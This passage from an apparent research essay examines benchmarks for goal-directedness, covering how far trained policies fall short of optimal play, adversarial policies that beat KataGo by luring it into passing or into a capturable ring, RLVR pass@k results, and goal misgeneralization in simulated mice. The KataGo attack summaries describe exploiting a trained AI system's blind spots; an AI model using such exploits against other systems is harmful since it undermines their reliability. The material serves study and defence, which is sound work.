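The first sum lets the learner correct any starting error, however large, and the second makes the effects of chance die away. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both conditions. The mouse's constant step of one half satisfies only the first, which does no harm in a maze where nothing happens by chance. But if the cheese is there only half the time, the entry for the last move should be 0.5, and with a constant step it never settles there. It lands at 0.5 or above after every run with cheese and at 0.5 or below after every run without.

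Real training breaks these conditions. It ends after a finite time, and in Go no learner could visit every position even once. With a neural network, correcting one value also changes others. Suppose a single parameter $w$ gives one cell the value $w$ and the next cell the value $2w$, and there are no rewards, so both values should be zero. With the discount of 0.9, the update for stepping from the first cell to the second pulls $w$ towards $0.9\times2w=1.8w$. If training includes this step far more often than the steps that follow it, $w$ grows without limit. Practical algorithms have ways to prevent this, but no theorem guarantees that they reach the optimum. Policy-gradient methods can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would be better.

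Failing to try everything can be the most serious of these problems. In Campolo's row of states, one of the two actions leads back to the start, so a learner that moves at random makes the 20 forward moves in a row needed to reach a reward in the 21st state only about once in a million attempts. Until then, its table contains only zeros and it learns nothing. A planner with a map would find the reward at once. A trained policy can therefore fall short of the best possible result by anything from a little to all of it, and only measurement can show how much.

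### Games with known answers

Chess programmers have worked backwards from checkmate to build endgame tablebases, which are databases of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to check Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so slow wins did not count as mistakes. They tested a strong network and a weak one that had received only 60 updates from a random start. The table adds up their results for about 20.6 million four-piece positions.

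| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,061,880 (10.0%) | 171,936 (0.83%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

Training and search each removed most of the errors, and together they left about one mistake in 29,000 positions. In endings with a queen against a rook, where only 3.4% of positions are draws, the strong network without search made mistakes in 2% of the drawn positions and 0.15% of the won ones. This fits the idea that a network learns least about the positions it practises least, although Haque and colleagues did not check how often drawn positions came up in training.

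Four-piece endings are among the easiest in chess. Husna and Müller (2025) note in *Analysing KataGo* that some difficult five-piece endings were far beyond even the strongest available Leela network with deep search.

More recent results show a much larger gap in games that look simpler than chess. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top left square loses. Exact solvers exist for both games. In 60 games of Connect Four against itself, the program chose a best move 78.5% of the time and never played a whole game without an error. On 56 positions reached by random moves, its rate was 58.9%. (The solver's score also rewards quicker wins, so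 some of these errors may only be slower wins.)

Chomp on a square board has a simple winning strategy. The first player leaves an L with two equal arms, then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The program played perfectly on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards whenever it had a winning move. No such strategy works on boards that aren't square, and on 9 by 10 and 10 by 11 boards the program made a mistake on the first move of every game.

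Kong and colleagues then added a training signal that raised the probability of the solver's moves, and left the search and self-play unchanged. The program played all 60 games perfectly on the 10 by 11 board and 34 of 60 on the 9 by 10 board. In Connect Four it improved only to 84.9%. So at least in Chomp, the network was capable of much better play than self-play alone had produced. By the standard of bounded optimality, ordinary training had not found the best program for the machine.

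### Beating a superhuman program

Nobody can solve full-size Go, but one can look for an opponent that a program cannot handle. A policy's exploitability is how much its worst opponent gains over the result of perfect play on both sides:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\pi)-v^*$$

Here $V(\pi',\pi)$ is the expected result of the opponent $\pi'$ against $\pi$, and $v^*$ is the result with perfect play. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero. Go has around $10^{172}$ possible states, so nobody can calculate the maximum over all opponents, but any opponent that does well against $\pi$ gives a lower bound.

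In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for opponents that could beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and the adversary's tree search used KataGo's own network to predict its replies. The first adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing when this ended the game in a loss. After they blocked this trick, a second adversary learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. This adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

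If a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and the players draw colours at random, perfect play gives 0.5. The adversary's 97% win rate against KataGo therefore means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. The same KataGo is far stronger than the best human players, and the adversary loses to amateurs. KataGo seems close to the best possible when judged by ordinary games, even though its exploitability is near the maximum.

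Theory allows for this. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable strategy, but actual self-play need not. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original adversary, but a fresh one still won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
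- Tseng and colleagues alternated nine rounds of training attackers and defenders. The last attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 positions. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, this fell to 4% at 4,096.
- They replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The ring attack still worked.

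The defences helped, since attackers needed new variants and mostly won less often against heavy search. But people can easily see how to avoid the ring trap, whereas KataGo learned to avoid only particular versions of it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

Two papers support measuring worst-case performance separately. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that closely matched agents in a digital card game were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though each agent had only one such test. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compared 432 attackers on six defended agents and found that the most damaging attackers differed from one agent to the next, so an agent that withstands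 one attack may still fail against another.

KataGo also lost a match to a human in July 2026, but it gave its opponent a handicap. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 (2026), in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two games to one with a two-stone start. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, values this start at about 17 points and adds that KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours. A perfect player could have lost these games too, because nobody can win from a lost position unless the opponent makes mistakes. The match limits how far ahead of the best human KataGo can be under these conditions, but it is little evidence of how far KataGo is from perfect play.

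### The luck of the run

Two runs of the same training program can produce quite different policies, because chance affects the network's starting parameters and the actions it tries. A number called the random seed determines these chance events. Henderson and colleagues studied this variation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017). In their most surprising result, as described in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), they ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, averaged the runs in two groups of five, and got learning curves that seemed to come from different algorithms. All the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) mentions published code that searched for the best seed.

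Five runs are too few to average out luck. If the final scores of single runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and two sets of five runs differ only by luck, the difference between their averages still has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2/5}\approx0.63\sigma$.

These studies used older algorithms, but the problem persists, as the 14B model's differing runs in Çağatan and Zhao's island task show. A researcher who uses a single run as the benchmark may happen to get a poor one, and a researcher who keeps the best run has a benchmark that tends to rise with the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average $1.16\sigma$ above the mean, and the best of ten is $1.54\sigma$ above it.

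### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Language models start reinforcement learning with a great deal of ability already, so one can ask whether training gets everything out of them and whether it adds anything. The dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer to a problem in mathematics or coding and gives a reward for a correct one. The usual yardstick is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

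$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

A problem that a model solves once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original (base) models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

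The same process can produce both parts of this result. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 1%, and training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from about 26% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues also subtracted the trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256 to measure how far training had made the base model's ability reliable. For six algorithms, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points on problems similar to those in training. This is the most direct figure for incomplete optimisation in language models, but it probably overstates how much improvement was possible. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts matches the answer key, whereas a model that answers once has to select a line of reasoning without the key. Pass@256 also counts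 lucky guesses, although Yue and colleagues found sound reasoning in at least one attempt for 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved on one test.

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training was too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and reports gains of 14.7% in mathematics and 54.8% in logic puzzles. These gains alone don't refute Yue and colleagues, because the model could also have achieved them by using its old abilities more reliably.

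Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, make almost the opposite diagnosis. Training usually samples about eight attempts per problem. If even one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8 and pass@256 is already practically 1, so further practice on that problem can't extend what the model can solve and can only narrow the range of solutions it tries. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Ordinary training also made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

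Hard problems have a further difficulty, the same one as in Campolo's row of states. A common training method scores each attempt by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If every attempt fails, every $\hat A_i$ is zero and the problem teaches the model nothing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got round this by showing the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of its ability before each of three rounds of training. Across five models, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models on average, while ordinary training left it 0.5 points below. The teacher's solutions brought in something from outside, so this shows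 that reinforcement learning can build on a hint, not that it would have got there alone.

Studies of the models' internals have not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that emerged during training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) finds that training changed the models' outputs but not how they represent arithmetic errors internally. Both findings could be true, since the papers examined different things.

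The two sides may also disagree less than they seem to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves simple skills until the model can chain them into solutions that it could not produce before. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds about one time in eight. Training has then only improved skills the model already had, but the model now regularly produces a complete solution that it almost never produced before. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), takes the compatible view that training mostly helps the model select correct answers more reliably where the base model already succeeds, and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

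Both sides' results show that a language model given standard training on a goal falls well short of what training could achieve from the same starting model, and that more training of the same kind can lower its pass@256.

### Scoring people with imperfect engines

None of this has stopped chess and Go players from using trained programs as their yardstick. Amateurs and professionals alike study with KataGo. In chess, a program such as Stockfish or Leela rates each position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a player's score is the average loss per move:

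$$\text{average loss}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[E(\text{best move}_i)-E(\text{move played}_i)\big]$$

If the best move leaves a player half a pawn ahead ($E=50$) and the move played leaves them a fifth of a pawn ahead ($E=20$), the player loses 30 centipawns. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) used this measure in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* to compare the two programs' errors.

An advantage of this kind of scoring over focus is that it measures how much a move worsens the player's position, so a player who picks a different but equally good move is not marked down. The evaluations also come from a trained network combined with search, so the benchmark is partly a planner.

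An engine that scores people doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose players A and B truly lose $L_A$ and $L_B$ centipawns per move, and the engine misjudges these losses by $b_A$ and $b_B$ on average. The measured difference between them is

$$(L_A-L_B)+(b_A-b_B)$$

An engine ranks two players correctly whenever its errors in scoring them differ by less than the true difference between the players. If A loses 60 centipawns per move and B loses 30, the engine's errors would have to favour A by more than 30 to reverse the order. If they lose 6 and 4, favouring A by 3 is enough. But an engine can certify that a player is perfect only if the engine is perfect too. For this reason, *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) judged human players only in positions simple enough for tablebases.

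Requiring the engine to be better than the player is therefore not quite right. Errors that affect all players alike cancel out, but an engine's blind spots can favour one player over another. Husna and Müller compared KataGo with an exact solver on Go endgames. In one problem the only winning move was at K1, but KataGo gave K1 less than a 40% chance of winning and eventually chose a losing move, even after examining more than 200,000 positions. It would give a student who found K1 a worse mark than one who copied its mistake. With more search, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then declined. The ring attack suggests that KataGo could similarly mark an amateur down for rescuing a group that it wrongly considered safe.

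An engine is most likely to misrank players when they are near its own level, when positions are unusual, or when one of them learned from the same engine and shares its errors. Where no exact answer exists, researchers can still find some errors by looking for contradictions in the engine's evaluations. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) tested whether Leela's evaluation changed when the board was mirrored or when a player made the only legal move. It should not change in either case, so any difference reveals an error, although an engine can be consistent and still wrong.

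### Measuring the gap in open-ended tasks

Nobody can compute the best possible way to write software or do research. Researchers could start with tasks that they built to have a known best solution, such as programs with planted faults or large mazes described in text, and make the tasks steadily harder. At each level of difficulty, they would train copies of one language model with ordinary reinforcement learning, using at least ten seeds and continuing until the score stopped improving. They would train other copies on the best solutions, as Kong and colleagues did with their solvers, and test both groups on new tasks.

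If copies came close to the best score whether or not they saw solutions, incomplete optimisation would matter little for such tasks. If only those that saw solutions came close, poor exploration would explain the difference, and its size would show how far the trained policy falls short as a benchmark. If neither group came close, the network or how well it generalises would be the limit. The way results changed with task difficulty would then indicate what to expect where no solution exists.

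When someone later finds a better solution to a real open-ended task, the trained policy fell short of the best possible by at least the size of that improvement. A long period without improvement is weaker evidence that the shortfall is small, because different systems can share a blind spot. For years, nobody discovered that Go programs could not handle a ring of stones.

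## The same three agents scored against each benchmark

Three mice, agents A, B and C, take turns in a corridor where the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A always goes right. B goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side it is on. C always goes towards the cheese. Most people would say that C is after the cheese, that B probably is too, and that A isn't. Not every benchmark gives that order. In the table, a higher number means stronger pursuit of the cheese.

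| Benchmark | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with cheese always on the right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Final policy, trained with cheese on both sides | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Any policy from that training, including early ones | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Planner: share of correct moves | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness, in nats | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Average reward over environments, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
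| Average reward, weight 0.9 on right-hand cheese | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Capability-relative, if all three could always succeed | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Capability-relative, if A can't sense the cheese and B can't avoid its slips | undefined | 1 | 1 |

### Against trained policies

To compare a mouse with a trained policy, take the difference between their chances of going right, and average it over the two positions of the cheese. One minus this disagreement is the mouse's focus. Suppose training always put the cheese on the right and yielded the policy "always right". With the cheese on the right and then on the left, the disagreements are

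$$d_A=\frac{|1-1|+|1-1|}{2}=0,\quad d_B=\frac{|0.8-1|+|0.2-1|}{2}=0.5,\quad d_C=\frac{|1-1|+|0-1|}{2}=0.5$$

So A, which ignores the cheese, gets full marks, and C does no better than B.

If training covers both sides and ends with a policy that always finds the cheese, the disagreements become 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. A learner that improves gradually from 50% to 100% passes through 80%, so if intermediate policies count, B's disagreement is also 0. A's stays at 0.5, because any policy equally good on both sides differs from A by 0.5 on average.

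The choice of distance also matters. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, B is 0.43 from a trained mouse that errs 1% of the time and 0.88 from one that errs 0.1% of the time, so a slight improvement in the reference roughly doubles B's distance from it.

In *Focus*, Shimi suggested requiring that training update every state at least once. This would exclude the training with cheese only on the right, at least if the learner must actually visit each state. But one visit may have very little effect. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained simulated mice in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and varied the share of mazes where it was somewhere else. With standard training, the mice kept heading for the corner until that share reached about 10%. In another task, the cheese usually lay on a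 dish, and having it elsewhere in about 1% of mazes was enough to stop the mice from heading for the dish instead of the cheese.

The corridor example shows why a few exceptions may not be enough. If the cheese is on the left in a share $\alpha$ of training runs, A earns $1-\alpha$ on average, $\alpha$ below the best possible. Training that stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best can therefore end with A whenever $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. When $\alpha$ is below 0.2, A even earns more than B.

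They also tested training methods that select mazes with high regret, where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible reward. In the corridor, such a method would keep putting the cheese on the left for A, whose regret there is 1, while B's regret is 0.2 on either side. In the corner task, all these methods worked when 1% of mazes had the cheese elsewhere. The most advanced one worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to one maze in 100,000, when a graph algorithm solved each maze to provide the exact regret. When it estimated regret from the mouse's own results, it did worse than standard training in a harder task with keys and chests. So the most reliable trained policies came from training that used an exact planner.

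Scoring focus in the environment where the distance is largest, as Collman proposes, would also reveal A's lack of focus. If each side counts as a separate environment, the policy trained on the left goes left, and A's disagreement with it is 1.

### Against planners

A planner always moves towards the cheese, so the share of correct moves is 50% for A, 80% for B and 100% for C. These match the results for the final policy trained on both sides, because that policy is optimal.

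B and C score 0.19 and 0.69 nats on maximum entropy goal-directedness, like the two mice in the earlier corridor example. For A, let $q$ be the probability that the soft-optimal model assigns to a move towards the cheese. A makes such a move half the time, so the model's average log-probability is $\tfrac12\ln q+\tfrac12\ln(1-q)$. This is highest at $q=0.5$, where the model predicts no better than chance, so A scores 0.

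If the goal is to be on the right, A scores 0.69, while B and C score 0 because they go right half the time. When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues have the researcher choose some target variables and take the highest score over all utility functions of those variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, three utility functions effectively cover the possibilities: the mouse may prefer getting it, prefer missing it, or be indifferent. A scores 0 on all three. If the targets include where the mouse ends up and where the cheese was, A and C tie at 0.69.

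The score also adds up over decisions, so B scores 1.9 nats over ten runs, nearly three times what C scores in one run. Scores are therefore comparable only between tasks of the same size, or after dividing by the maximum.

### Against idealised optimisers and the mouse's own abilities

Universal intelligence averages reward over environments and gives simpler ones more weight. The two environments here are "cheese on the right" and "cheese on the left", with a reward of 1 for getting the cheese. With equal weights, the three agents average 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With a weight of 0.9 on the right, A gets $0.9\times1+0.1\times0=0.9$, while B still gets 0.8, as it does under any weights. A scores higher than B whenever the right-hand environment has more than four times the weight of the left-hand one. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so this happens if "cheese on the left"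 takes over two bits more to describe than "cheese on the right". A different choice of reference machine could easily cause that difference.

The capability-relative score puts random behaviour at 0 and the best the mouse could do at 1. A random mouse gets the cheese half the time. For B, the score is

$$\frac{0.8-0.5}{0.8-0.5}=1\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{0.8-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.6$$

depending on whether its slips are unavoidable or it could always succeed. If A can sense the cheese, its score is $(0.5-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0$. If it can't, no policy available to it does better than chance, and the formula gives $0/0$.

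Now suppose the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and A still always goes right, as before. If A can't sense the cheese, this is the best it can do, and its score changes from undefined to 1. If A can sense the cheese, its score is $(0.9-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.8$, higher than the 0.6 of a B that could always succeed.

### Errors, information and cost

| Benchmark | Errors that leave the score intact | What the researcher must know | Main cost |
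|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policies | Those that training on the goal also produces | The reward function, the training situations and how much training counts | Many training runs for each goal |
| Exact planner | None, except choices between equally good moves | How the environment works | Search, which becomes impractical in large or partly hidden environments |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | None, though chance errors cost less when the costlier ones are rarer | How the environment works, and which goals or variables to consider | Repeated planning at different levels of rationality |
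| Idealised optimiser | Those that the best use of the same evidence would also produce | A prior over environments | Nobody can compute it exactly |
| Capability ceiling | Those the system can't avoid | What the system is able to do | Separate tests of each ability |

The trained benchmark treats A's habit as full pursuit if training produced that habit. This is a reasonable way to judge whether A behaves like a typical product of training on cheese, but a poor way to predict whether A will go where the cheese is. A planner's standard is more useful for deciding whether to trust a system with a task, because B's slips hurt the user whether or not B could avoid them. The capability ceiling is suited to judging whether B is holding back.

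The differences grow when the environment changes. Suppose the cheese is now always on the left, so A never gets it. A's focus is still 1 when measured against a policy trained with cheese on the right, but its share of correct moves is 0. Its maximum entropy score for cheese rises from 0 to 0.69, or falls to −0.69 with the optional minus sign. Its capability-relative score is −1 if it can sense the cheese. If it can't, the score depends on whether "always left" counts as a policy it could have followed, since a mouse that can't smell could physically go left every time but would have no reason to.

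Even simple tasks can require many runs to get the necessary information. Everitt and colleagues ran each model 810 times on their block tasks, 30 times for each combination of task or subtask and number of blocks. Thirty runs still leave considerable uncertainty. If B gets the cheese in 24 of 30 runs and could always have succeeded, the 95% margin of error on its score of 0.6 is about ±0.29. Uncertainty about the ceiling would widen this margin.

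Shimi called it unfeasible to train policies from every starting point and for every amount of training, even with a single algorithm. A researcher might settle for 50 training runs, combining ten random seeds with five ways of placing the cheese, and save 20 policies from each run. That would give 1,000 reference policies for one goal in one corridor.

### Where the agent ends

The scores also depend on what counts as part of the mouse. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines agency by four conditions: a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to that goal. The paper argues that judging each condition requires a prior choice, and it calls the set of choices a reference frame. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°", much as A fits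 the goal of being on the right.

B's scores depend heavily on where one draws the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. A learning program often uses a random number generator, which can be counted on either side. Suppose such a generator causes B's slips. If it is part of B, then B chooses wrongly one time in five and its maximum entropy score is 0.19 nats. If it is part of the corridor, like a slippery floor, then B chooses correctly every time and its maximum entropy score is 0.69 nats. Its capability-relative score is then 1, because the slips are unavoidable and no agent could do better.

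Abel and colleagues argue philosophically, without a formal proof, that these choices are arbitrary. "Arbitrary" seems too strong here. A researcher could make B hungrier or offer it better cheese. If B then slips less often, at least some of the slips were under its control, and a frame that counts all of them as part of the floor gives wrong predictions. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as one possible principle for choosing a frame.

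### Does the score belong to the mouse?

Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical. They conclude that a score describes only the relation between a system and the model used to observe it. The predictive measure is based on Dennett's intentional stance, which allows several descriptions of a system's goals to be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. Claiming that the measure has found the system's real goal would therefore contradict the view that justified the measure.

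The corridor supports part of this argument. If the cheese is always on the right, "wants cheese" and "wants to be on the right" both predict A perfectly and both score 0.69. Watching more of those runs won't separate them. But when the cheese is on the left and A still goes right, the hypothesis that A reliably seeks cheese fails for every observer. Two researchers who use the same benchmark on the same runs will get the same number. The argument is right that the score is a relation, but that relation is a matter of fact, like salt's solubility, which depends on the liquid but can still be measured.

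Their objection about granularity, meaning how finely to specify a goal, is harder to answer. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues makes it precise. If the mouse's choice affects its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, its score towards any goal about hunger can't exceed its highest score towards goals about the cheese. C will look at least as directed at cheese as at relief from hunger, even if hunger is all it cares about. One could feed C first and see whether it still goes for the cheese, which is roughly how psychologists separate habits from goals in animals. This works for hunger, but there are endless possible further goals.

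Looking inside the mouse may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They also cite research on mice whose brains track progress through a task instead of representing a specific goal, and suggest that AI systems might work similarly.

Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to observe features such as persistence in realistic simulations, without assuming any goal. Moving the cheese to see what A does is a very small simulation of this kind, and it does separate A from C. However, an observer who wants to measure persistence has to decide what the system is persisting at, which means assuming a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that simulations may not match real use, particularly as that use changes. Their position is more moderate than their title suggests, since they accept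 that goal-directedness measures can have practical value if researchers state the assumptions and use the measures only where these hold.

Language models kept a stable ranking in Everitt and colleagues' block tasks, which is some evidence against a purely relational reading. A stronger test would score the same systems with different formulas in unrelated environments. If the order still held, a common trait would explain it better than the choice of model would.

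### What behaviour can't reveal

Even if an agent has a definite goal and definite beliefs, its behaviour in one environment may not be enough to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt study this problem under generous assumptions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They assume that the agent acts as if it has a model of cause and effect that correctly predicts the results of its actions in the training environment. They also assume that the agent maximises expected utility and that the observer knows its utility function. They ask whether the observer can then rule out any action after a known change to the environment.

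Suppose someone is about to move the cheese to the left, and the observer wants to rule out that the mouse will go right. Let $p$ be the share of training runs in which the cheese was already on the left. In those runs, going left earned 1 and going right earned 0, and the mouse knows this. In the other runs the cheese was on the right, and nothing in training shows what would have happened if someone had moved it. The mouse might believe that cheese moved in those cases is fake and that the real cheese is still on the right. In the worst case, then, the mouse's expected advantage from going left is

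$$\Delta_{\min}=p\times1+(1-p)\times(-1)=2p-1$$

The observer can rule out going right only if $p$ is above one half. With cheese on the left in 10% of runs, the worst case is −0.8. As that share approaches zero, the worst case approaches −1, and the mouse's behaviour provides no information about what it will do.

This applies a theorem by Bellot and colleagues. The theorem is exact in that, when the condition fails, there is always some internal model that fits everything the observer saw and doesn't make the other action worse. More behaviour of the same kind therefore can't help, but experiments can. If the mouse also learned from runs in which someone deliberately moved the cheese to the left, the advantage is 1 and the prediction is certain. If the mouse knows that something about the cheese's position will change but not what, the observer can't rule out anything.

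Weaker assumptions widen the bounds. In an example where a medical AI chooses between two treatments, allowing its beliefs to be slightly wrong lowers one worst case from −0.4 to −0.55. An agent might also ignore utility differences below some threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the observer of the mouse would need $p$ above 0.65.

Uncertainty about the goal is a much bigger problem. Suppose the mouse values something that is present in at least a share $a$ of the cases where it gets the cheese. The bound from the medical example then becomes $ap-1$ in the corridor. This is never above zero, so the bound can't rule out going right. This applies to A when the cheese has always been on the right, because nobody knows whether A values the cheese or the side.

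These are worst cases over every possible internal model, including strange ones such as a belief in fake cheese. The mice of Abdel Sadek and colleagues did better. Standard training usually produced mice that followed the cheese once it was away from the corner in about 10% of mazes, far below one half. At lower shares, the mice went to the corner. These mazes don't match the theorem's setting exactly, but the result suggests that trained networks are more predictable than behaviour alone can guarantee.

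Arghal and colleagues cite these limits and the objections of Rajcic and Søgaard as reasons to study a system's internal representations as well as its behaviour. A researcher could use a probe to test whether the side the cheese is on can be recovered from A's internal activity. If it can, A probably senses the cheese, though it may be unable to use the information. A researcher could also reward A separately for indicating which side the cheese is on, as in the subtasks of Everitt and colleagues. If A succeeds every time and still goes right in the corridor, its capability-relative score is 0. If it does no better than chance, it may be unable to sense the cheese, or it may not be trying in this test either.
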